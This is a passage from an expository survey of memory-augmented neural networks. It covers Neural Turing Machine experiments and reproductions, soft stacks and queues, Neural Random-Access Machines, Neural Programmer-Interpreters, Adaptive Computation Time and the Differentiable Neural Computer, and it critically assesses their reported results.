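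The Neural Turing Machine copied lists of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. On a list of 120 it made a few more small errors and one large one, in which it wrote one vector twice and so pushed every later vector back one place. A head that failed to advance for one step would have this effect. The output was nearly a correct copy, but the measured error was high because random vectors shifted by one place disagree in about half their bits.

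To find out what the network had learned, Graves and colleagues plotted the weightings of its heads during a test. Almost all the weight was on one row at a time, and the network read the rows in the same order in which it had written them. They summarized the program roughly like this:

```
go to the starting row
until the end marker arrives:
    write the input to the current row
    move forward one row
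return to the starting row
repeat:
    output what is in the current row
    move forward one row
```

A human programmer would write much the same program. The result is stronger evidence of a learned algorithm than the 99% accuracy on addition in *Learning to Execute*, because the network worked on lists several times longer than any in training and the researchers could see how it did so. However, the designers had already built in the main operations, which were writing to a row, moving forward one row and jumping back to a row by its content. The network only had to learn when to use each. The result shows that a well-chosen design can let gradient descent find one particular program, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent can find programs whose steps are not built in.

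Graves and colleagues illustrated the longer copies with single examples. Aleš (2016), in a short report whose main title is also *Neural Turing Machines*, tested 10,000 lists at each length. He trained on lists of up to 20 vectors in which the number of 1s was not exactly half the number of bits, and tested on lists in which it was exactly half, so no test list could have appeared in training. At 120 vectors, 36 of the 10,000 copies had a single wrong bit, and none had the displacement that Graves and colleagues saw. Aleš describes these results as representative and doesn't say how many training runs he made, but the results show that the displacement isn't inherent in the design.

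### Counting the repeats

In repeat copy, the network also receives the number of times to write the list, and must finish with an end marker. Graves and colleagues wanted to see whether the network could learn a simple loop around the copy program. Within the training range, both the Neural Turing Machine and the LSTM solved the task perfectly.

They then doubled the length of the list or the number of repeats. The LSTM failed at both. The Neural Turing Machine was almost perfect on lists of 20 vectors. With 20 repeats, it went on copying the list fairly accurately but had not learned when to stop, and it produced an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

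Graves and colleagues blame the way they presented the number of repeats, as a single value scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If they scaled it over the training range of 1 to 10, 10 repeats became about 1.6 and 20 repeats became about 5.0, far larger than any repeat value the network had seen in training. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't test another way of presenting the number. A program with a real counter would have to convert this value into a count and subtract one after each copy, and nothing in the training data required a method that works beyond ten repeats.

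Aleš found a similar but puzzling weakness. After training on up to 10 vectors and 10 repeats, his network made at least one error on 78 of 10,000 sequences with 20 vectors and 10 repeats. It made errors on 4,418 with 10 vectors and 20 repeats, but on only 104 with 20 vectors and 20 repeats. A correct loop would not do worse on the shorter list, so the network had presumably learned something more complicated than copying the list and then counting down. Aleš left the question to future work.

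### Associative recall and prediction

The third task tests whether the network can use one piece of data to find another. The network reads a list of items, each made of three 6-bit vectors. It then receives one of the items again and has to output the item that came after it in the list. If the list is A, B, C, D and the query is B, the correct output is C.

The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feedforward controller, the trained machine was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice as long as the longest lists in training, and its average error on lists of 15 items was still below one bit per sequence.

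The plots of the memory again showed a recognizable method. At the end of each item, the network wrote a compressed summary of that item to a single row. When the query arrived, the network computed the same kind of summary, looked it up by content and moved forward one row to the start of the next item. This is perhaps the most impressive of the five solutions, because the network learned to summarize items and to combine lookup with shifting in a way that the design allowed but did not specify.

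Dynamic N-grams is a prediction task. Graves and colleagues drew up a table of 32 probabilities, one for each possible run of five bits, that gave the chance of a 1 coming next. They generated 200 bits from the table, and the network had to predict each bit from the ones before it. Every sequence came from a new table, so the network had to estimate the probabilities as it went along. The best possible prediction is

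(N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of 1s and 0s that have followed the same five bits so far. If a run has come up three times and a 1 followed twice, the prediction is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

The Neural Turing Machine did slightly better than the LSTM but never reached the optimum. Graves and colleagues believe that it used its memory as a set of counters, because it returned to the same row whenever the same five bits came up. The program it learned was about right, but its addressing was unreliable. They traced one of its clear mistakes to the network apparently reading the row for 01111 when the last five bits were 01101.

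### Sorting by priority

In the last task, the network received 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would learn heapsort, a standard method that arranges data in a binary tree. They plotted where the network wrote each vector and found that the memory row was close to a linear function of the priority. The network then read the rows in order.

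The network's method resembles bucket sort, a sorting algorithm that uses the size of each number to decide where to put it. If the numbers are spread evenly over a known range, bucket sort is faster than heapsort because it never has to compare them with each other. The network takes one step for each input and one for each output, so it had 20 steps to read the vectors and 16 to write them. Picking out the top 16 of 20 in order by comparing pairs takes at least 57 comparisons in the worst case, so the network could have done it that way only by making several comparisons in one step. Writing each vector straight to its place fits within the available steps.

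The method works only because Graves and colleagues drew the priorities uniformly from −1 to 1. If a linear rule spreads that range over 128 rows, each row covers about 0.016, so 20 vectors with priorities between 0.50 and 0.51, which heapsort would sort correctly, would all be written to one or two rows and overwrite one another.

Even uniform priorities should cause collisions. With 20 random priorities and 128 rows, the chance that at least two fall in the same row is about 79%. The network must have either handled collisions somehow or made errors because of them, but Graves and colleagues don't discuss this. They also report no tests on longer lists or on priorities from another range. It seems fair to call the learned method a sorting procedure for this kind of input, but not a general sorting algorithm.

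The Neural Turing Machine beat the LSTM by a wide margin on this task, but it needed more read and write heads than on the others. With a feedforward controller, it worked best with eight. A feedforward controller has no memory of its own, so with one head it can only transform one stored vector at a time, and it needs at least two heads to compare two vectors. Graves and colleagues used five heads with an LSTM controller, which can remember what it read earlier.

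### Reproducing the results

Graves and colleagues did not publish their code, and other researchers had trouble training the machine. In *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (2015), Zhang, Yu and Zhou at IBM ran the copy and associative recall tasks at least five times for each design. The original design usually learned when the memory was small, but it had difficulty learning with a large one, and its error sometimes jumped sharply after seeming to settle. It rarely converged on associative recall. Two of their designs, which had a second block of memory to smooth out changes in the first, converged more often.

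Zhang and colleagues remark that "in theory" every run of every model should converge, and they suspect that the random starting weights explain why some runs failed. No theorem guarantees that the Neural Turing Machine will converge. Gradient descent can be applied to the machine because every part of it is differentiable, but it may not reach a good solution.

The most detailed reproduction was Collier and Beel's *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018), which found seven open-source versions. The developers of three reported that the gradients sometimes became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation, which ended the training. Others reported slow learning or did not say how fast their versions learned. These problems arose partly because the original description did not specify several details, including what the memory contains before the first input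 and where the heads start.

Collier and Beel compared three ways of filling the memory at the start. They set every entry to 0.000001, or drew the entries at random, or let training choose them. They trained ten networks for each method on three of the five original tasks, and the constant value was the fastest every time:

| Task | Training time with learned values, compared with constant | Training time with random values, compared with constant |
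|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times as long | Not solved in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times as long | 1.35 times as long |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times as long | 5.3 times as long |

Five of the seven existing versions initialized memory with random values. Collier and Beel suggest that random contents may give a trained network a memory unlike any it had in training. Content-based lookup may also be part of the reason. If every row starts with the same tiny value, an unused row matches every key equally well and adds almost nothing to what a head reads. Random rows match some keys by accident and add noise. On the copy task, the initial contents determined whether training succeeded, although they don't affect which programs the machine could run with the right weights.

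With the constant value, the machine learned about as fast as Graves and colleagues had reported. An LSTM took four to five times as long on copy and didn't solve associative recall in the time allowed. Collier and Beel conclude that their version is stable and reliable. The evidence mostly supports this, but they plot the median of ten runs, and up to four of those could have failed without it showing. They also tested only on inputs of the same lengths as in training, so they confirmed how fast the machine learns but not the more interesting claim that its programs work on longer inputs.

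Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, did test longer inputs. They trained each network five times and reported the best one, measured on 1,000 sequences:

| Task | Training | Test | Wrong bits per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Up to 20 vectors | 120 vectors | 0.00 |
| Long copy | Up to 40 vectors | 200 vectors | 16.04 |
| Repeat copy | Up to 10 vectors and 10 repeats | 10 to 20 of each | 405.10 |
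| Associative recall | 2 to 6 items | 6 to 20 items | 7.66 |
| Priority sort | 20 in, 16 out | 20 in, 20 out | 24.41 |

The copy result was reproduced very well, but the results on the other tasks were not. If the vectors had 8 bits, as in the original, an average repeat-copy answer was about 1,800 bits long, and more than a fifth of those bits were wrong. If the associative-recall items were also the original size, each answer had 18 bits. A network that guessed would get nine wrong, which is not much worse than 7.66. Graves and colleagues had reported less than one bit of error at 15 items, but they used a feedforward controller with four heads, and Le and colleagues used a single head. The copy program therefore seems to be robust across research groups, while success on the other tasks depends much more on the details of the setup.

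### Limits of the machine

Researchers disagree about whether the Neural Turing Machine is Turing complete. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) counts it as Turing complete because it extends a recurrent network. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, write that it can model only Turing machines with bounded space. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, accept both descriptions, since the design is Turing complete in an idealized sense but any particular machine with finite precision and fixed memory is not.

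A recurrent controller is already Turing complete without the memory if its numbers can have unlimited digits. The memory is useful only in practice, where its size is fixed. Graves and colleagues built a machine with 128 rows of 20 numbers, which hold 81,920 bits at 32 bits per number. On the copy task, a list of more than 128 vectors wrapped around to the first row and overwrote the start of the list, so the test with 120 vectors was already close to the limit.

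Since the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of rows, someone could in principle add rows to a trained machine, as Siegelmann imagined adding a disk to a computer. But lookup by content would get weaker. With β = 10, a perfect match gets 99% of the weight among 128 rows, but only 2% among a million rows if all the others have a similarity of 0. The controller would have to produce a larger β than it had needed in training.

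Large memories are also slow, because soft addressing accesses every row at every step. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes a related machine that reads and writes only a few rows at a time. Over 30 random starts, it learned to copy about as quickly as the Neural Turing Machine and learned associative recall and priority sort faster. So the machine did not need to access every row to learn, and doing so may even have slowed its learning. Other researchers went further and had each head choose a single row, which requires a different training method.

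Time is limited as well as memory. In these experiments the controller took one step for each item it read or wrote, much like the LSTM in *Learning to Execute*, so an algorithm that needs many passes over its data would run out of steps, however much memory the machine had.

Each trained machine also runs only one program. A universal Turing machine reads its program from the tape, but a Neural Turing Machine's program is in its controller's weights, and Graves and colleagues trained a new controller for every task. When Le and colleagues gave one network two tasks in a row, it often failed even if it could learn each separately. It could not solve copy and associative recall in combination, and on copy followed by repeat copy, one network used the reading pattern of repeat copy throughout. Le and colleagues got better results by storing several sets of controller weights in a second memory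 and letting the network switch between them.

Two years later, the original team and new colleagues identified three faults in how the machine manages its memory (Graves, Wayne et al., 2016, *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*). First, nothing prevents the machine from writing one block of data over another. Second, it cannot mark rows as free after using them, so it runs out of space on long inputs. Third, if a head jumps to a distant row while writing a list, the machine keeps no record of which row came before the jump. These faults don't matter when a network copies 20 vectors into an empty memory, but most ordinary programs would run into all three.

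## 2015 and 2016: stacks, pointers, execution traces and the Differentiable Neural Computer

Before that team repaired these faults in late 2016, researchers at Facebook, Google and DeepMind had built several other networks with external memory. Some used a simpler memory that was easier to control, such as a stack. Others were given ready-made instructions, or were shown every step of the procedure they were supposed to learn. Some of these networks worked on far longer inputs than the Neural Turing Machine had, but their designers had supplied more of the solution in advance.

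### Soft stacks and queues

A stack has no addresses, so a controller only has to learn when to push and when to pop. In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov made these actions differentiable by performing all of them at once, each in proportion to its probability. Let s[0] be the top of the stack and v the new value, and let p, q and n be the probabilities of pushing, popping and doing nothing. Then

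new s[0] = p · v + q · s[1] + n · s[0]

new s[i] = p · s[i−1] + q · s[i+1] + n · s[i]

Suppose the stack holds 1, 1, 0 from the top down, and the network pushes a 0 with probability 0.9 and pops with probability 0.1. A certain push would make the top two values 0 and 1, but here they become 0.1 and 0.9, and these errors accumulate with each uncertain action.

Joulin and Mikolov trained the network to predict the next symbol in a stream of strings from one language, with nothing to mark where each string ended. They began with short strings, went up to n just below 20, and tested up to n = 60. These are the percentages of lengths that each network predicted correctly, where a score of about 33% means that it handled only the lengths in its training data:

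| Language | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Stack network | Stack network with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 23.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 13.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 23.3 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 33.3 | 100 | 43.3 | 100 |

For the last column they made the actions discrete at test time, which stopped the blur from building up. This had a large effect on aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, where the network had evidently learned the right sequence of pushes and pops but performed it too imprecisely for long strings. Rounding had helped Giles and his colleagues in the same way when they extracted automata from their networks.

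One trained network used two stacks to process aⁿb²ⁿ. The first grew with each a and shrank with each b, so it was empty after n b's. The second grew during those n b's and shrank during the next n, so the network could use it to determine when the string should end.

Counting doesn't require a stack, and Joulin and Mikolov expected that an LSTM with better-chosen settings would reach 100% on all five languages. The stack was more useful for memorizing a string and reproducing it in reverse, where the LSTM did not generalize to longer strings. Even with the stack, gradient descent alone was often not enough on the harder tasks, so they restarted it from new random weights. They left out algorithms such as sorting because their network had only one step to predict each symbol.

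Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, objected that this kind of stack mixes its levels together and so loses information. They returned to the method of Sun and his colleagues from 1993, in which the network pushes and pops fractional amounts, and extended it from symbols to vectors. A stored vector never changes. It has a strength s(i), and only the strength changes. If A(i) is the total strength of the vectors above it, a pop of size u has this effect:

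s(i) ← max(0, s(i) − max(0, u − A(i)))

The network then pushes a new vector with its own strength and reads a total strength of 1.0 from the top of the stack. Suppose a vector x has strength 0.6 and a vector y on top of it has strength 0.8. A pop of 0.9 removes y completely and leaves x with 0.5. If the network then pushes z with strength 0.7, it reads 0.7z + 0.3x.

Grefenstette and colleagues also built a queue, which removes items in the order in which they arrived, and a double-ended queue, or deque, which the network can use from both ends. They trained LSTMs with each kind of memory on strings of 8 to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of 65 to 128. The table gives the percentage of test strings that each network got completely right, with the best plain LSTM for comparison:

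| Task | Plain LSTM | With stack | With queue | With deque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Swap neighboring symbols | 2 | 0 | 55 | 53 |
| Move verbs to the end | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add gendered articles | 99 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The plain LSTM correctly copied 98% of strings of the training lengths. It could store strings of up to 64 symbols but had not learned a method that worked on longer ones.

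The first two rows also show that the choice of memory matters. A queue returns items in their original order and a stack returns them in reverse, so a researcher who chooses the right one has already supplied most of the algorithm. The deque results are better evidence of learning, because the controller had to learn which end to use. When swapping neighboring symbols, the networks with a queue or deque usually made errors only on the last two symbols.

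At first, success depended heavily on the random starting weights. If the controller started out popping more than it pushed, it removed each vector one step after storing it. Nothing later in the string then depended on that vector, so gradient descent did little to increase pushing. Grefenstette and colleagues fixed this by starting the bias for popping at −1, which lowers a typical initial pop from about 0.5 to about 0.27. This didn't change which programs the network could represent, but every random start they then tried on short copying tasks led to the right algorithm.

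### Hard addressing

Soft addressing gets slower as the memory grows, and it can't be used with tools that accept only definite commands, such as a search engine. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore tried hard addressing in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015). Their controller has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the heads on the input and memory tapes move one cell left, one cell right or not at all, and the controller either writes an output symbol or waits.

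A choice between cells has no slope, so they trained the moves with Reinforce, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The network picks its moves at random from the probabilities it has computed. Training then changes the weights θ in proportion to

Σₜ (Rₜ − bₜ) · ∂ log p(aₜ) / ∂θ

where aₜ is the move at step t, Rₜ is the reward from that step onward, and bₜ is the reward that a second network expected. Moves that turn out better than expected become more likely. Ordinary backpropagation still trained the network's decisions about which symbols to write.

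This method learns only from moves that the network happens to try. If reversing a short string takes ten steps, and at each step the network chooses one of three moves for the input head and whether to write or wait, random choices would produce a particular sequence about once in 60 million attempts. Partial credit for each correct symbol helps, but Zaremba and Sutskever still found that without a curriculum the network learned nothing beyond strings of about five symbols. They lengthened the strings whenever the network's error fell below 20%, and always included some of the hardest examples, as they had done in *Learning to Execute*.

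They tried two controllers. One was an ordinary LSTM, and the other had additional built-in connections that could copy a symbol directly from the input to the memory or the output:

| Task | LSTM controller | Controller with copying connections |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Solved | Solved |
| Keep one of every three identical symbols | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse | Failed | Solved |
| Repeat the input two or three times | Failed | Solved |
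| Reverse after reading the input only once | Failed | Solved |

Zaremba and Sutskever call the need for these connections a drawback, because the connections help only with tasks that rearrange symbols. Only the last task in the table gave the network a memory tape. In the others, it could move back and forth over the input instead, so most of these results are little evidence about whether it can learn to use a memory.

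The machine failed at adding long numbers, even in base 3, and at repeating an input that it could read only once. It did reasonably well at sorting, but with an ad hoc method that kept much of the data in the controller instead of on the tape.

The controller can wait any number of steps before writing, and the tape can be as long as necessary, so the machine is Turing complete in principle. Zaremba and Sutskever write that it is nevertheless "not very powerful because it is very difficult to train", and that none of the tasks it solved needs more than linear time. They capped the number of steps because training with unlimited time was unstable and too slow.

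### Pointers and built-in instructions

Ordinary programs rely heavily on pointers, numbers that give the address of another memory cell. In a linked list, for example, each item has a pointer to the next one, so the items can be anywhere in memory. The Neural Turing Machine has no natural way to store a fixed address. Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever's *Neural Random-Access Machines* (2015) introduced a network that can store an address and follow it.

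Kurach and colleagues argue that all Turing-complete networks can compute the same things given enough steps, but that very deep computations are hard to train, so in practice the number of steps is small. What a network can learn therefore depends strongly on its basic operations, just as what fits into a few lines of code depends on the programming language. They gave their machine 14 operations, including reading, writing, addition, subtraction, comparison and the constants 0, 1 and 2. At each step, an LSTM or feedforward controller connects these operations into a small circuit, which runs on a few registers and the memory.

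To make this differentiable, the machine stores in each register a probability for every possible integer. Suppose a register holds 3 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, and the circuit adds it to itself. The machine treats the two inputs as independent, so it gets 6 with probability 0.81, 7 with probability 0.18 and 8 with probability 0.01. No integer added to itself gives 7, so uncertain values can produce impossible results. The controller receives only the probability that each register is zero, so it has to do its arithmetic with the built-in operations.

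The machine learned from inputs and outputs alone, and its results split sharply into easy and hard tasks:

| Task | Largest training inputs | Training error | On longer inputs | With hard choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, increment, copy, reverse, swap | 15 to 20 items | 0 | No errors up to 50 | Identical |
| Permute an array | 6 | 0 | Almost perfect | Identical |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list | 10 | 0 | Strong | At least 70% error |
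| Search a linked list for a value | 6 | 0 | Weak | At least 70% error |
| Merge two sorted arrays | 10 in total | 1% | Weak | At least 70% error |
| Follow a path through a search tree | 10 | 0.3% | Strong | At least 70% error |

For the last column, Kurach and colleagues replaced every mixture of options in the trained machine with the single most probable one. This changed nothing on the easy tasks. To copy an array, the trained machine kept the distance between the old and new arrays in one register and the current address in another. At each step it read a value, added the distance to the address, wrote the value there and moved on. Kurach and colleagues checked the circuits for copying and incrementing by hand and found them correct for arrays of every length, given enough steps, which is much stronger evidence than a test on long inputs.

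On the last four tasks, however, the machine failed when it had to make definite choices. It had low training error and sometimes did well on longer inputs, but it relied on mixtures of values instead of a sequence of definite operations. It's hard to say whether this counts as learning a program. Stack networks had improved with rounding, presumably because their soft actions were close to the right discrete ones. Kurach and colleagues suggest that penalizing uncertain values late in training might help here.

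Finding good weights also took many attempts. On the hard tasks, most combinations of training settings never got past the first level of the curriculum, with errors of 50 to 70%. Even with the best settings, only about 11% of random starts reached zero error, and only about 1% did so without random noise added to the gradient. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports a similar effect on a pointer task, where more than ten times as many of 100 random starts reached a correct solution with noise as without it. Kurach and colleagues write that the usefulness of computationally universal networks depends entirely on whether backpropagation can find good weights for them, and their own results were mixed by that standard.

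### Learning from execution traces

Reinforcement and input-output examples leave the network to work out the procedure for itself. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, instead trained a network on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a program's operations. For addition, the network has a scratch pad with four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, and one pointer in each row. The trace for 96 + 125 starts roughly like this:

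```
add
    add one column
        write 1 in the answer row
        carry
            move the carry pointer left
            write 1
            move the carry pointer right
    move all four pointers left
    add one column
        ...
```

Each line is either a basic action or a call to a smaller program. All programs share one LSTM, which receives any arguments, the digits under the pointers, and a vector that identifies the current program. It outputs the next program to call, its arguments, and whether the current program should stop. When a smaller program ends, the LSTM returns to its earlier state and continues with the program that made the call.

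During training, the network always receives the correct next call, so it never has to discover a procedure by trial and error. It learns many small decisions, such as whether to carry when the digits are 6 and 5. Because each program calls others, the traces the network has to learn are also short. A bubble sort of N numbers takes about N² steps, but each sweep through the array takes only about N.

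Reed and de Freitas trained the network to sort arrays of 2 to 20 digits, with 64 traces for each length. It sorted arrays of up to about 60 digits, while an ordinary LSTM trained on the same number of examples failed on arrays longer than 25. When they trained only on arrays of length 20, the network was almost perfect after 8 examples, and the LSTM needed more than 250.

The comparison makes the new network seem to have learned from less data than it did. In Reed and de Freitas's version of bubble sort, an array of 20 numbers takes 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons each, so 8 traces contain 3,040 labeled comparisons, whereas an input-output example gives only the sorted array.

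With arrays of length 60 or more, the pointers took the wrong number of steps as they swept across, which suggested to Reed and de Freitas that counting was the limit. The training traces showed every step and the scratch pad signaled when a pointer was at either end of the array, so even complete traces did not guarantee a correct program. A later version addressed this problem by letting programs call themselves.

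For addition, Reed and de Freitas trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. After a reviewer asked for a better comparison, they also gave an ordinary LSTM the same task in three formats:

| What the network received | How far it worked |
|---|---|
| Both numbers as one line of text | One or two digits |
| Digits lined up in columns, with the answer due at the end | About 5 digits |
| Digits lined up in columns, with one digit of the answer due at each column | Just over 2,000 digits |
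| Execution traces and a scratch pad with pointers | 3,000 digits, the longest tested |

The third format is the column-by-column addition that three ReLU units can do. The ordinary LSTM got twice as many training examples in that format, but no traces, pointers or scratch pad. Much of the result on addition therefore probably comes from handling one column at a time, and less of it from the traces. Reed and de Freitas similarly conclude that keeping each operation local greatly improves generalization.

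They also trained a single network on 21 programs for addition, sorting and turning pictures of cars to a standard view. It added 10-digit numbers with 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for a network trained only on addition, and did about as well as the specialized networks on the other tasks. They then froze the LSTM and taught it to find the largest number in an array by learning only two new program vectors. This worked perfectly and left the other programs intact, although the new program mostly called the existing sort.

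Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018) considered the original design limited in which programs it could interpret and how easily it could learn them. In *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, they added four built-in patterns for combining programs, so the shared network had fewer and simpler programs to interpret.

### Learning how many steps to take

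Most of these networks made a fixed number of updates for each input symbol. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let an ordinary recurrent network learn how many updates to make before moving to the next symbol. After each update, an extra unit outputs a halting value between 0 and 1. The network stops when these values add up to at least 0.99, and its new state is a weighted average of the states it passed through.

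For example, if the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after the third update. The first two states get weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the last gets the remaining 0.2. Training minimizes

error + τ · (number of updates + remaining weight)

where the term in brackets, 3.2 in this example, is added up over all the inputs. Without this penalty, the network would keep computing for as long as it could. Graves notes that finding the smallest sufficient number of steps in general would mean solving the halting problem, so the method only encourages the network to stop early.

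The results also depended on the exact form of the penalty. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps instead, the network learned to avoid the penalty while still computing for many steps. It put nearly all the probability of stopping on the first step, then made the numbers in its final state so large that they dominated the average despite their tiny weight.

Graves tested parity, a chain of logic operations, addition and sorting, with 20 networks for each value of τ:

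| Task | Sequences with errors, ordinary network | With adaptive time |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a 64-entry vector | Almost 40% | Below 5% |
| Up to 10 logic operations per input | About 20% | Almost none |
| Sorting 2 to 15 numbers | About 12% | About 6% |

Adaptive networks also solved addition perfectly at every value of τ he tried, and the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits, as it should for column-by-column addition. The improvement in sorting required about nine times as much computation in the best networks.

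The parity result is less surprising than it looks, because Graves presented all the bits at once, which gave an ordinary network only one step to combine them. A recurrent network can easily compute parity if it reads one bit at a time. Graves acknowledges that he designed all the tasks except sorting to favor the new method. Adaptive time made little difference in predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, a task he did not design for it.

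The experiments also don't separate the benefit of choosing the number of steps from the benefit of taking more steps, because the ordinary networks always took one. Adaptive time removes one obstacle to running arbitrary programs, but Graves tested on inputs of the same sizes as in training, so the results don't show that the networks learned procedures that would work at any length. The results also depended strongly on τ, which he had to choose by hand.

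### The Differentiable Neural Computer

The Differentiable Neural Computer, which Graves and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2016, keeps the controller and soft lookup of the Neural Turing Machine but manages its memory better. It tracks how much each memory row is in use with a number between 0 and 1. Writing to a row raises the number, and the controller can lower it after reading. The write head can then choose a free row, so it can reuse space and is less likely to overwrite something important.

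The machine also keeps a matrix L that records the order in which it wrote to its rows. L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to row i immediately after row j. If w is the weighting of a read head, Lw moves the head to the row the machine wrote to next, and Lᵀw, which uses the transpose of L, moves it back to the row before. Suppose the machine wrote to row 3, then row 90, then row 41. A head on row 90 can move forward to 41 or back to 3, whereas a head of the Neural Turing Machine could only shift to row 89 or 91.

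The network can also run with a larger memory than it had in training. But the number of link entries grows with the square of the number of rows, so 128 rows need 16,384 entries and 10,000 rows need 100 million. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) describes high memory consumption as an obstacle to training large versions, and uses a slimmer memory with lookup by content to answer questions.

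Graves and colleagues first tested the machine on bAbI, a collection of 20 types of simple question about short, computer-generated stories. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and the question is where the football is. After training on 10,000 examples of each type, a single network averaged 3.8% error and exceeded 5% on only two types. The best previous network trained on all 20 types together averaged 7.5% error and exceeded 5% on six. Graves conceded in ITPro's *Google DeepMind just learned to read the London Underground map* that the puzzles look trivial to people. They test whether a network can combine stored facts, but each fact is simple and the vocabulary is small.

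The graph experiments required longer procedures. The network read a list of connections, such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line", and then had to answer questions about them. Training used random graphs, starting with small ones and easy questions. Graves and colleagues then tested the trained networks on part of the London Underground and on an invented family tree, without retraining:

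| Task | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a given route | Seven steps on the Underground | 98.8% |
| Work out a family relationship | Four-step relations in the family tree | 81.8% |
| Find a shortest path | All four-step paths on the Underground | 55.3% |

Plots of the memory show how the network followed a route. It first wrote each connection to a separate row, then wrote the steps of the route in order. To answer, it used one read head to go through those steps by following the temporal links, and another to look up the current station and line by content and read off the next station. This is a procedure with a loop, and it worked on a map the network had never seen. It also closely matches the network's built-in operations, because each step needs only one lookup.

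Finding a shortest path requires a search, and the memory plots suggested that the network explored connections outward from both ends until the two searches met. This is a sensible method, but the network found a correct shortest path only about half the time. Limited time may be part of the reason. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (2024) argues that much depends on the "planning phase", the steps in which the network can work with its memory between receiving a question and answering it, and that the network needs more of these steps.

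The family questions are also impressive, because the network had to infer what each relation meant from questions and answers. It learned labels for 400 relations, such as "maternal great uncle", each of which stands for a chain of up to five connections that the network never saw.

The best LSTM that Graves and colleagues found in an extensive search averaged only 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson in following routes, after almost two million examples. The Differentiable Neural Computer completed the whole curriculum after about one million. Since the LSTM never got past the first lesson, we can't infer from this comparison how an LSTM that had mastered small graphs would have done on larger ones.

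In the last experiment, the network moved numbered blocks on a board to satisfy a goal such as "block 6 below block 2". It received several goals, then the name of the one to carry out, and it learned from a reward rather than from examples of correct moves. The lessons gradually added blocks, goals, conditions and moves. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground* reported that a network without external memory could not finish the first lesson. Graves and colleagues could predict the network's first move from its memory at the time it stored the goal, many steps before it had to act. They concluded that it had made a plan, though the test shows only that the memory contained information that predicted the move.

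Wayne and Graves (2016) wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *Differentiable neural computers*, that these machines learn to use memory and produce answers "completely from scratch". This is true of the controller's weights, which start random. But the designers built in lookup by content, the allocation of free memory rows and the links between successive writes, and they ordered the training lessons by difficulty.

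The Differentiable Neural Computer's new memory management also had flaws. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking* (2019) proposes changes to how the machine searches its memory, frees rows and keeps its links sharp. *State-Space Constraints Can Improve the Generalisation of the Differentiable Neural Computer* (2021) addresses a remaining weakness, the handling of inputs whose lengths did not occur in training.

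### What the designers supplied

These systems are difficult to rank against one another because nearly every group used different tasks and input formats. Zaremba and Sutskever note that even the difficulty of addition depends on how the digits arrive. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and most show that supplying part of the solution helped the network generalize. Copying connections raised the number of tasks the hard-addressing machine solved from two to five. An LSTM handled just over 2,000 digits when asked for each digit of the answer at its own column, compared with about 5 when asked for the whole answer at the end.

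Solomonoff's argument about short programs suggests why. A program that copies an array is short in a language with pointers and addition, and much longer in one with neither. A shorter program can be identified from fewer examples and is easier for gradient descent to find. Execution traces help by breaking one long search into thousands of small decisions. A curriculum helps by providing a series of easier problems before the hard one, without describing the procedure.

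Training on execution traces leaves less for the network to discover. To produce traces of addition or bubble sort, someone must already have a program that adds or sorts. A network trained on them can still be useful, for example to apply a known procedure to images, but it cannot find an algorithm that nobody knows. In *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020), hard memory access makes learning where to read and write a simple classification problem, but the training data must contain the right memory accesses. *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture* (2019) also replaces the soft reads and writes of the Differentiable Neural Computer with hard ones, and adds separate modules that manipulate the data.

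The trade-off isn't exact. Reed and de Freitas's network was trained on every step of bubble sort and failed at 60 numbers, while the random-access machine learned to copy arrays of any length from inputs and outputs alone. But copying is much simpler than sorting, and the machine had an instruction for each part of it. A deque also did as well as a queue at copying and as well as a stack at reversal, even though it left the controller more to learn.

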